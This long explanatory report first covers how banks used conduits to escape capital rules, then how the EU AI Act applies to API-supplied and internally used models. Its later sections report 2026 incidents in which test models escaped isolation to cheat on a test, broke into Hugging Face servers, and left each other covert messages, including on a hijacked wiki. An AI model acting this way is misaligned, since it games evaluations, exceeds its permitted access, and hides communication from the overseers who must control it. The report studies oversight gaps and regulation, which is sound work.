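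A bank could stay on the bottom row by writing the commitment for a year at a time. Real arrangements required a little more capital, because the bank often added a credit guarantee on 5 to 10% of the conduit's assets. With a 10% guarantee on $100 of assets, the bank needed 80 cents of capital before 2004. Afterwards it also needed 72 cents for the liquidity guarantee on the other $90, or $1.52 in all. Banks saved less capital when their conduits held top-rated securities, because those had a risk weight of only 20% and a bank that owned $100 of them directly needed only $1.60.

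Banks nearly lost this saving in 2003. Enron, an energy company, had hidden debts in similar vehicles, and after its collapse the US accounting standards body told companies to put such a vehicle on their own balance sheets if they bore most of its risks or rewards. Banks would then have needed full capital for many conduits. Regulators temporarily exempted them from this requirement and made the exemption permanent in July 2004. In the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), they wrote that sponsoring banks generally faced limited risk, but that even a short liquidity guarantee exposed a bank to bad loans. They had proposed a factor of 20% for these guarantees, which would have required $1.60 of capital on $100 of ordinary loans. Seven of the 13 comment letters called this too high, and the regulators settled on 10%.

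They did keep conduits in the leverage ratio, a cruder test that compares capital with everything on a bank's balance sheet. Banks got around this by selling *expected loss notes* to outsiders. The accounting rule put a conduit on the balance sheet of whoever bore most of its expected loss in an average year, which was tiny because its assets rarely defaulted. Selling notes worth about 10 cents per $100 of assets was enough to move a conduit off the bank's balance sheet, though the bank would still bear nearly all the loss in a severe downturn. Citibank restructured conduits with $93 billion of paper and left less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its books.

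There is good evidence that banks were avoiding the capital rules. Paper with liquidity guarantees from commercial banks grew from $500 billion in September 2004, just after the exemption became permanent, to $900 billion in July 2007. Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduits, and their banks sponsored none. The rating agency Moody's wrote in a 2003 guide that a bank could finance customers through a conduit without "holding incremental regulatory capital".

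The timing alone would prove little, since those years were also a credit boom. Acharya and colleagues compared 126 large American and European banks. Those with less equity relative to their assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees, but not more with credit guarantees. The two guarantees gave investors almost the same protection, but only the liquidity guarantee reduced the capital a bank had to hold. If weaker banks had just wanted more conduit business, the pattern should have appeared for both.

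The run began on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate. Outstanding paper fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. Every investor with a liquidity guarantee got full repayment, and only 2.5% of all paper defaulted by the end of 2008.

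The sponsoring banks took most of the losses. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming that the conduits' assets lost 5 to 15% of their value. The banks' exposure was large compared with their capital. At the start of 2007, Citigroup had sponsored $92.7 billion of paper and had $90.9 billion of core capital, while the Dutch bank ABN Amro had sponsored paper worth more than twice its core capital.

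### The size of the unregulated part

Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave figures for early 2007 in *Reducing Systemic Risk in a Dynamic Financial System* (2008). Conduits and similar vehicles held about $2.2 trillion, and hedge funds held about $1.8 trillion. Another $2.5 trillion of assets relied on overnight loans in one large market, and the five big investment banks had combined balance sheets of $4 trillion. Together these come to $10.5 trillion, compared with about $10 trillion for the whole banking system. The total probably counts some assets twice, since investment banks were large overnight borrowers. Geithner (2010) put the total at about $8 trillion at the peak, which he still described as almost as large as the traditional banking system.

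In *A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets*, Federal Reserve economists Arseneau, Brang and colleagues (2022) sorted American financial institutions by whether an agency supervised their soundness, and added up the assets in each group for every quarter from 1980 to 2020. Unregulated institutions held about 35% of the total until the late 1990s and about 25% in 2020. The decline should surprise anyone who reads Goodhart as predicting that assets would steadily move out of regulation.

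The shorter swings fit his argument better, at least before 2008. The economists removed the long-term trend from the unregulated share and from the ratio of private debt to national income, then compared what was left. In the first twenty years the two moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.67, so credit booms came with a larger role for regulated firms. In the last twenty years the correlation was 0.40. Credit and the unregulated share rose together before the financial crisis, and the economists regard this pattern as a useful warning sign, though they do not say that either caused the other.

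Their method depends heavily on which institutions count as regulated. Money market funds and securities dealers do, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises them, even though both suffered runs in 2008. Pension funds count as unregulated, although their members cannot all withdraw at once. Some of the long decline may only reflect pension funds' shrinking share of finance. Hedge funds and private equity firms are missing for lack of data.

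The study also shows how much lending had moved between regulators. Banks and other deposit-takers held about two-thirds of regulated assets in the early 1980s and about one-third by the early 2000s. The Federal Reserve's annual stress tests, which estimate whether big banks could survive a severe recession, now cover institutions that hold only about 20% of regulated assets. A company can therefore leave the part of financial regulation designed for runs and still be regulated.

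### Repairs after 2008

The fix for conduits was the most direct. New accounting rules brought most bank-sponsored conduits onto their sponsors' balance sheets, and in 2010 US regulators ended the capital exemption. The market never returned to its 2007 size. This was partly because investors no longer wanted the paper, but the rule changes did remove the main reason for choosing a liquidity guarantee over an ordinary loan.

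Money market funds were harder to fix. After 2008 the SEC let them charge withdrawal fees or suspend withdrawals in an emergency to stop a run. When the pandemic frightened investors in 2020, the prospect of being locked in gave them another reason to leave early, and the Federal Reserve had to lend again, much as it had in 2008. Federal Reserve History concludes that the measure made the runs worse, and the SEC largely withdrew it in 2023. Much of the industry has moved into funds that hold only government securities. These funds face lighter rules because their investments are safer, so here the difference in regulation was useful because it pushed money toward safer investments.

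Congress also adopted a version of Goodhart's proposal for large firms. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators, designate a non-bank whose distress could threaten the financial system and place it under Federal Reserve supervision. The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and GE Capital, General Electric's lending arm. The council released GE Capital in 2016, after it sold most of its business. A court struck down MetLife's designation the same year, and the council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. GE Capital's release is arguably a success, since Goodhart wanted firms to have the option of shrinking. The other cases show how much this power depends on courts and on whether the officials in charge want to use it.

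Designation is *regulation by entity*, in which the rules apply to a company and cover its whole business. Under *regulation by activity*, the rules apply to anyone who does a particular thing. The Congressional Research Service's *Shadow Banking* lists the second approach as a way to reduce arbitrage, because changing the type of company would no longer change the rules. Volcker's test for fund shares was an early example. But someone has to define the activity, and the liquidity guarantee shows how a firm can satisfy a definition while doing what the rule was supposed to prevent. Regulation by entity avoids some of that trouble because the regulator considers all of a firm's risks together, but it misses the small firms and requires the regulator to name the large ones. Some proposals for AI would likewise regulate the developer as a whole.

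Private credit has revived the debate. Investment funds lend directly to companies, often ones that would once have borrowed from a bank. Tougher bank capital rules since 2008 are one common explanation for the funds' growth. Most of their money comes from pension funds, insurers and other investors who have agreed not to withdraw it for years, so a run is less likely than it was at a conduit. However, banks lend to these funds, and some funds aimed at individuals allow limited withdrawals every quarter. The main dispute is how much of the risk would return to banks in a downturn. Arseneau and colleagues' measure probably misses most of this lending because it leaves out private investment funds.

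### The case for leaving some of it alone

Officials knew about much of this migration and accepted it. The Justice Department ruled on fund shares, Congress turned Volcker down, and bank regulators wrote the conduit exemption. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the Federal Reserve and other regulators saw the newer system as a safer and more dynamic alternative to traditional banking. Melanie Fein, a former Federal Reserve lawyer whose clients have included banks and mutual funds, calls shadow banking an invention of the regulators. She objects to counting money market funds as shadow banking because, she argues, they are already highly regulated.

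Her argument is strongest for the early years of the funds. By 1979 the caps on interest were a poor rule. They let large depositors earn close to market rates while small savers could not, and President Carter called them unfair for that reason. The funds gave small savers an alternative and helped persuade Congress to repeal the caps. A way around a rule can be an improvement if the rule does more harm than good, and extending the caps to the funds would have made matters worse. The runs of 2008 and 2020 are a separate problem, which the caps were never designed to prevent.

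The conduits are harder to defend on grounds of efficiency. If a conduit had been just a cheaper way to lend, banks should have been willing to use credit guarantees, which gave investors slightly better protection and required full capital. At the start of 2007, only 13% of the conduits' paper had credit guarantees, while 61% had liquidity guarantees. The regulators' approval doesn't settle the question either, because they believed sponsors faced limited risk when they gave it.

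### Differences between banks and AI developers

Banks moved lending into conduits to cut a cost that they could calculate precisely. The burden of AI rules on a developer is harder to estimate. Testing a model and writing a safety report take staff and time, but a delay or an embarrassing finding may do more harm, and developers have no standard formula for estimating that harm. Developers also have strong commercial reasons, apart from regulation, to sell access through an API or keep a model to themselves. The conduits are therefore good evidence that companies will restructure to escape an expensive rule, but weak evidence that AI rules are burdensome enough to have this effect.

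Financial firms also report their balance sheets, which allowed economists to trace the perimeter of bank regulation over forty years and researchers to match 126 banks' capital to their conduits. Nobody has comparable figures for AI. A regulator can count published models, but it can't measure how much work a developer's unreleased models do or how many products run on a distilled copy of somebody else's model. If capability moved outside the rules, regulators could take much longer to notice than they would in finance.

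The risk in the conduits returned to the banks because the banks had promised to repay investors. Public money then supported the banks. In September 2008, the Federal Reserve financed their purchases of conduit paper from money market funds and required no risk-based capital for what they bought (Federal Reserve, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Leverage Capital Guidelines*, 2009). The rescues were costly, but they made the losses visible to regulators and gave them a strong claim to supervise whoever had needed help. Goodhart's explanation of why business leaves the regulatory perimeter could apply to AI, but nothing like a bank run would bring it back. An AI developer usually doesn't promise to cover losses from a copy that someone else has altered, and a patient whose hospital loses its records to an attacker has no reason to move money back into a regulated model.

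## The EU AI Act and models supplied through an API

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024. Most of its duties for general-purpose models depend on a developer placing the model on the market. The Act treats supplying a model through an API as one way of doing this, so a developer that keeps its model on its own servers and sells only access still has these duties. By contrast, a company running GPL software on its own servers owed nobody its source code.

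### The duties and who owes them

The Act treats finished *AI systems*, such as software that sorts job applications, separately from the models inside them. A *general-purpose AI model* is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for identifying them. A model qualifies if it was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, even if it was trained using 10^24 FLOP, because its abilities are too narrow.

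The *provider* of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the regulator, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also test the model, reduce its risks, report incidents, and protect both the model and the computers that hold it.

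A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which can be before training starts.

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. If company A pays company B to build a model and A then sells it, A is the provider. If A uploads its model to a website that company C runs, A is still the provider. A firm in Lisbon that uses A's API to build a hiring tool is normally the provider of the tool, while A remains the provider of the model. Each has its own duties, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains.

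### How the definitions cover an API

Under Article 2(1)(a), the EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the market in the Union, wherever the company is based. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as first making the model available on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making it available as supplying it "for distribution or use" on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. If a Canadian developer lets customers in Lisbon send requests to a model in Toronto, the customers can't distribute the model, because they never receive a copy, but they can use it. Amendments in July 2026 did not change these three provisions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

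The Canadian developer could still argue that it supplies answers, not a model. Article 3(63) makes this harder to argue because it defines a general-purpose model as one that can do a wide range of tasks "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". That phrase only settles what counts as a general-purpose model, but Recital 97 lists ways of placing one on the market, including libraries, APIs, downloads and physical copies. A recital is part of a law's preamble and can't create a duty by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles. The word "use" in Article 3(10) can easily be read to include use through an API.

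The guidelines give more examples. A developer places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the Union through:

- a software library or package
- an API
- a public website from which people can download it
- a physical copy
- a cloud computing service
- a copy on the customer's own computers
- a chatbot on a web page
- a mobile app.

Only customers who download the model get a copy of it; those who use the API or the web chatbot don't. This difference matters under the GPL but not under the AI Act. The Commission's last example, which covers some internal uses, raises different problems.

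Some examples in the draft guidelines did not mention the EU. The final version ties every example to the Union market, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out. A model that Americans have used through an API for a year is therefore not yet on the Union market if nobody has supplied it there.

The model rules also apply to a company that sells its model only as part of a finished product. Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own chatbot and sells the chatbot has placed the model on the market too, so it has duties for both the model and the chatbot.

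The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and a company that challenged the API example would also have to show why the recital doesn't undermine its case. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as practice develops, but in May 2026 its website still listed only the July 2025 version.

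Supply through an API creates a further difficulty for a law modelled on product safety, because the developer can retrain the model after it goes on the market, and customers may not notice. The European Commission deals with this by treating everything the developer makes from one large pre-training run, the main stage of training, as the same model. The developer must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

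This broad idea of a model, awkwardly, can give retrained versions of older models extra time to comply. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm. The guidelines apply the later date to such a model throughout its life, so a developer that launched a model in June 2025 and retrained it a year later could claim that date for the retrained version. A model from a new pre-training run would not qualify, so the extra time will matter less as developers replace their older models.

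### Why the drafters included APIs

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by intended purpose, such as hiring or policing, and a language model that could help with either did not fit these categories. But the proposal already defined making a system available as supplying it for distribution or use, wording the Commission adapted from EU product law.

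OpenAI had offered access to GPT-3 through an API since 2020, so the legislators who filled the gap knew about this way of selling a model. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a text that covered general-purpose systems however the provider placed them on the market. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on "foundation models", its term for large models with many uses. Its text expressly included models provided as a service.

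The hardest argument came later that year, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They wanted to regulate the uses of AI and have codes of conduct cover the models. Because the dispute was over whether to regulate models at all, an exemption for APIs would not have settled it. The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 kept binding duties and made them stricter for models with systemic risk.

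The Act had two advantages over the 1991 GPL. Companies were already selling language models through APIs when it was drafted, and product law supplied a definition that did not require a copy to change hands. The Act is therefore good evidence that legislators can cover a delivery method they know about. It is weaker evidence that they can cover methods not yet invented, although recital 97 introduces its list of delivery methods with "including", so a new way of supplying outside customers would probably be covered.

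### A developer that excludes the EU

The definitions are still met only if somebody places the model on the Union market, and a developer outside the EU can try to avoid that market. Suppose the Canadian developer has no European customers but sells API access to a company in Brazil. The Brazilian company uses the model, unaltered, in software that summarises medical records, and sells the software to hospitals in Portugal.

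According to the guidelines, the model reaches the EU market when the software does, and the Canadian developer is normally the model's provider. But the Brazilian company is the provider of both the model and the software if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". That exclusion must also cover building the model into products meant for sale there.

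| What the Canadian developer did | Provider of the model | Provider of the hospital software |
|---|---|---|
| Sold access to a software company in Portugal | The Canadian developer | The Portuguese company |
| Sold access to the Brazilian company without excluding the EU | The Canadian developer | The Brazilian company |
| Sold access to the Brazilian company and clearly excluded the EU | The Brazilian company | The Brazilian company |

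The Brazilian company could perform only a few of the model duties in the last row. It could hire a representative in the EU and write a copyright policy, but it couldn't apply that policy to training that had already taken place, or check whether the developer had respected authors who did not want their work used. It also couldn't honestly summarise training data it had never seen. The technical documentation has to describe the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and the developer may have disclosed none of this.

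If the model had systemic risk, the company would also have to test it and protect it from theft. The company could run some tests through the API and report serious incidents that the hospitals told it about, but it could do very little to protect weights on a computer in Toronto. If the developer had given it a copy of the weights instead, the company could test and guard that copy but would still know nothing about the training data.

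Companies that modify someone else's model heavily enough to become its provider have to document only the modification. The guidelines offer no similar relief to the Brazilian company, which has not modified the model. This looks like an oversight. The Commission may have assumed that such a company would get the information from the developer or stop selling in the EU.

The rule makes sense if the aim is to keep undocumented models out of Europe. The Brazilian company can negotiate for the documents, choose another model or stay out of the European market. But if it sells the software there anyway, it has a duty to assess the model that it can't properly carry out. The developer could assess the model but has no duty to, and even a fine would not produce the missing documents.

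The European Commission would also have to find out about the sale, and the hospitals may not know which model their software uses. The Commission accepts complaints from firms that build on general-purpose models, but only about providers that have placed a model on the EU market. A complaint against the Canadian developer should therefore fail if the developer's exclusion is valid.

The guidelines require a clear exclusion of EU use, but they don't specify what the developer must do to enforce it. If the developer writes the restriction into its contract, learns about the Portuguese hospitals and keeps serving the Brazilian company, a court might reasonably doubt that it had excluded EU use, because it knowingly continued to profit from it. A developer that supplies its model through an API can't easily claim that it was powerless to stop this use, because it can cut off a customer that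 breaks the contract.

### The open-source exemption

Legislators deliberately made the duties for models below the systemic-risk class depend on how the model is delivered. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the regulator or prepare information for companies that build on the model. If the developer is based outside the EU, it doesn't need a representative there either. Open-source developers still have to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

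The exemption exists partly because open models help research and innovation, and partly because anyone can examine a published model, so the exempted documents add less. People can learn little from the weights about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties covering those two subjects remain.

To qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, a developer has to publish the model's weights and describe its architecture and use, including its abilities and limitations. Anyone must be free to obtain the model, use it, change it and pass it on. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires users to get further permission once they exceed a set number of customers.

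The Commission accepts copyleft terms, as well as safety terms that reasonably and fairly forbid uses posing a significant risk to the public. It is more permissive on restricting use than the Open Source Initiative, which objected to MongoDB's licence because it restricted the fields in which people could use the program.

The developer can't charge for the model, but it can sell optional support or extra tools. It loses the exemption if people can use the model only on the developer's own site and have to pay or view paid advertisements. A Canadian developer with a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore normally have three more duties if it sold the model only through an API than if it published the model under a suitable licence.

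A developer may offer a model as a hosted service before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. In the EU, the provider of a smaller model would presumably have the full set of duties until it published the weights.

The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk. Transparency is a poor substitute for the safety duties that apply to such models. Outsiders can test a published model for dangerous abilities, but the developer cannot take the model back if they find one.

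Developers of the most capable models therefore have the same legal duties whether they publish the models or sell access to them, but the work of meeting those duties differs. A developer that intends to publish the weights has to do most of its risk reduction beforehand, and guarding the weights against theft has little point once anyone can download them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, test models, require providers to reduce risks, and ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover and €15 million for one with €100 million.

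The European Commission writes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that the AI Office will continue the technical discussions it has held with developers since 2025, and may use its formal powers when discussions are not enough. Most of the relevant developers have signed the code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

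The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

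Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described some of the questions in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the companies. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

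These requests show that the Commission is using its powers, but they don't show whether it can check the answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Commission's strongest measure, withdrawal, is easier to carry out when a developer supplies a model only through an API, because the developer can then cut off its European customers, whereas it can't recall weights it has published.

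## Models kept inside a company or shown to a few partners

A Canadian model that a customer in Lisbon uses through an API is an easy case under the EU AI Act, because someone outside the developer can use it. Two events in 2026 raised harder cases. In April, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to about fifty chosen organisations. In July, an OpenAI model with no customers broke into another company's servers while OpenAI was testing it.

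### Mythos Preview and the Union market

The Act makes no exception for small releases, so supplying a model to one customer in the Union puts it on the market, even if Anthropic's usage credits covered the whole bill. Calling the release a "preview" would have done little to change that, since the partners were using the model to look for flaws in their own software, not testing it for Anthropic.

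Whether Anthropic had EU duties for Mythos Preview therefore depends on where the partners used it. Anthropic named its launch members but not the 40 or so other organisations, and even an American partner may have had engineers in Dublin or Munich. If one of those teams used the model for its work, Anthropic had probably placed it on the Union market and had to meet the duties that follow, including the safety duties if the model had systemic risk. If every partner kept it outside the Union, Anthropic had no EU duties for it yet.

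European officials wanted to examine Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic turned down a meeting about the model's cyber risks with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI gave the Commission access to one of its new models. Anthropic did offer ENISA access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

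The Commission could not require Anthropic to give it access to the model until its enforcement powers began in August. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it would then make sure it got access, if needed. In the meantime, about fifty organisations could see what the model found in their software, while European authorities depended on Anthropic's goodwill. If a European team was among the users, the Act's duties already applied, and the delay came from its enforcement timetable, not its trigger.

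The question became less important later in 2026, because the successor, Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. The duties apply to the model, so once Anthropic offers Fable in the EU, it can't treat Mythos as unreleased.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. The models had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet. They got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main reason was that the models were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers.

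Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 and did not intend to release. It is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI had meant the many copies of the model to work alone on separate tasks, but they found a way to leave each other messages and share what they had discovered. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the copies discussed were among those 198.

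OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one team noticed a model reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests, and within days the models had breached Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, and it said so publicly the next day.

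OpenAI already monitored the reasoning its models write out as they work, including in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. OpenAI had used some of its best protections only for released products, much as legislators reserve duties for them.

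Other developers have had similar accidents. Anthropic reported in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing, and Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

### The argument that the Act covers internal use

If Internal Model 1 had been on the Union market, OpenAI would have had to meet the duties for models with systemic risk, including reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. Under the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, companies have five days to report a cybersecurity breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If the five days had started on 20 July, the deadline would have been 25 July.

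According to The Next Web, these duties apply only once a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with this one. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that an unreleased model may still fall under the Act and that companies can't assume otherwise. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines the text in detail and calls the question open, but leans towards the view that the Act covers such models.

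Pistillo starts with AI systems rather than models. The Act applies to a provider that places a system on the market or puts it into service, and Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Suppose the Canadian developer builds a coding agent on its newest model and gives it to its own engineers in Lisbon. The developer has arguably put the agent into service, even though nobody has bought it.

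This brings the agent under the Act, but the systemic-risk duties apply to the model inside it. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Pistillo finds this the more persuasive way to bring the model under the Act. A model can do little work on its own. To write and run code for the engineers, it needs tools, permissions and a connection to the company's computers, and adding those makes it part of a system. Most serious internal use would therefore count as placing the model on the market.

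Another option is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include supply within the provider's own business. The Commission's guidelines give this reading some support, because their last example is a model used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights. Recital 97 correspondingly exempts purely internal processes that meet neither condition.

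The example would seem to cover an unreleased model that the Canadian developer used to screen dangerous requests to its European chatbot, but it would not cover one that only summarised staff meetings. A model that helps to build next year's model is harder to classify, and this case matters most for safety. Today's customers would notice nothing if the model stopped working, but the company's next product might depend on it. Pistillo is wary of the broad reading because it would leave little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

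If internal use never counted for general-purpose models, the Act could cover a company's in-house tool for sorting job applications but not its most capable model. That would be odd, because the Act places extra duties on the most capable models.

Where the model is used also matters. If only the staff in Toronto used the coding agent but sent its results to Lisbon, Article 2(1)(c) could still apply, because it covers systems whose output is used in the Union. But it mentions only systems, so it is less clear whether the model would be covered. A test that OpenAI ran entirely in the United States would be harder still to describe as own use in the Union, even if it harmed a European company.

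### The argument that it does not

The best argument against coverage is the wording of Article 2(1)(a). It applies the Act to providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Because both phrases appear in the same sentence, the omission was presumably deliberate. Recital 97 can't add a duty that the article leaves out.

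Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a system or model before the provider puts it on the market or into service.

Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as covering work done on a model, not work done with it. The Canadian developer could train and test its coding agent freely, but the exclusion would end once the engineers began to rely on the agent. This reading seems fair, though it probably leaves the Hugging Face test outside the Act, because OpenAI was still testing Internal Model 1. It applies more clearly to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had an early version available internally for six weeks before the April announcement, and any ordinary work that staff in the EU did with it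 in that time would have gone beyond testing.

As adopted in 2024, Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. That phrase describes a trial that a company plans to hold outside the laboratory. OpenAI's test reached the real world, but the company had planned to keep it inside the laboratory.

Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development. A developer could claim that all its internal AI research is scientific. Pistillo replies that recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately, and uses a test from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, to distinguish the two. REACH counts work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. It counts improving a factory's production process as product research.

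By analogy, a small model with a planted fault, built to test whether safety training removes it, would be scientific, but a model that helps the company use its chips more efficiently in training would not. The analogy is limited because AI research has no equivalent of the tonne, and some pure science, such as the work at CERN's particle collider, is done on an enormous scale. EU data protection law also defines scientific research much more broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. A court that followed that definition could exempt much of what AI companies do.

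The argument for coverage needs several steps, and no court has ruled on any of them.

| Step | Legal basis | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a system to the company's own staff puts it into service | Article 3(11) | Whether staff use is enough, and what "in the Union" means when the computers are elsewhere |
| The model inside the system then counts as placed on the market | Recital 97 | Whether a recital can fill the gap in Article 2(1)(a) |
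| The exclusions for research no longer apply | Articles 2(6), 2(8) and 3(63) | When testing ends and use begins, and whether commercial AI research is scientific |

OpenAI might have had duties even without any of this. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the breach and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI had to assess and reduce the risks of any model in the test that it was already selling in Europe, and this duty lasted throughout the model's life, including its use in tests. The duty would also cover Internal Model 1 if it came from the same pre-training run as a model on sale, because the guidelines would then treat the two as one model. OpenAI's post compares the two models' scale but does not mention a common origin.

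### What the AI Office can know

Even if the Act covers an internal model, the AI Office has to know the model exists. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules with three American laws and bills, two of which explicitly mention internal use. They found three gaps: it is often unclear whether a rule covers internal models, assessments at fixed points miss later changes, and regulators lack information.

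The dispute over recital 97 is an example of unclear scope. On assessments, Kwon and Casper point out that a company has little reason to keep an internal model stable. It can retrain the model on its own code every week, connect it to other models, or split it into several versions. The EU's code of practice handles this better than a yearly check would, because a company has to update its report when a model's abilities change materially, for example after it gets new tools. But the company decides what is material, so it could call each of ten changes minor even if each raised the model's score by 3% and together they raised it by about 34%.

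OpenAI's investigation found that serious forms of unauthorised communication between copies became more common during a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, so an assessment at the start of that run could have detected very little.

The information gap exists partly because the code requires a *model report* only when a company places a model on the market. These reports contain detailed test results and describe what the model can do. For a model kept inside the company, the AI Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework, which the code describes as "high-level", and reports of serious incidents.

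Model reports depend on market placement because the code is a way of complying with the Act and can't extend the Act's scope. A launch also gives the company a definite version to describe and a deadline for describing it. The company must state in the report how it has used the model, including to develop other models, so the AI Office eventually learns something about internal use. The AI Office would get no report on a model like Internal Model 1, which OpenAI never meant to release.

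Kwon and Casper don't quite reconcile this with their own reading of recital 97. They think most internal models in real use would count as placed on the market once the developer builds them into a system. If so, the report would be due then, even without a public launch. But the code's drafters probably had a launch in mind, and a company that sent nothing until the launch could say in good faith that it had followed the ordinary meaning of the words.

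The AI Office can demand further documents, but it has to know which model to ask about. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see live data, and with drug companies, which must submit their plans before a trial begins.

The Hugging Face breach mostly supports their account. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs in late May, and the outage in early July affected the company's own systems. Outsiders heard about the episode because the models attacked a company that noticed and announced it. If the models had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the public might not have known until OpenAI chose to disclose it.

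A separate case in 2026 is less reassuring about incident reports. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and filled it with about 18,000 posts, many of them messages to each other. OpenAI's monitoring missed this, and outside researchers found it. OpenAI later filed an incident report with the Commission, which confirmed receiving it but would not say when. It's unclear which duty the report was meant to satisfy, because nobody has shown that the takeover caused measurable harm. The Next Web also notes that neither OpenAI nor the Commission has addressed whether the agents ran on a released model.

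The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, as Mätzler mentions, so an employee could tell it about an internal model before anything goes wrong. This is only a partial remedy, because it depends on someone recognising the problem and being willing to risk their career to report it.

### The Commission's questions so far

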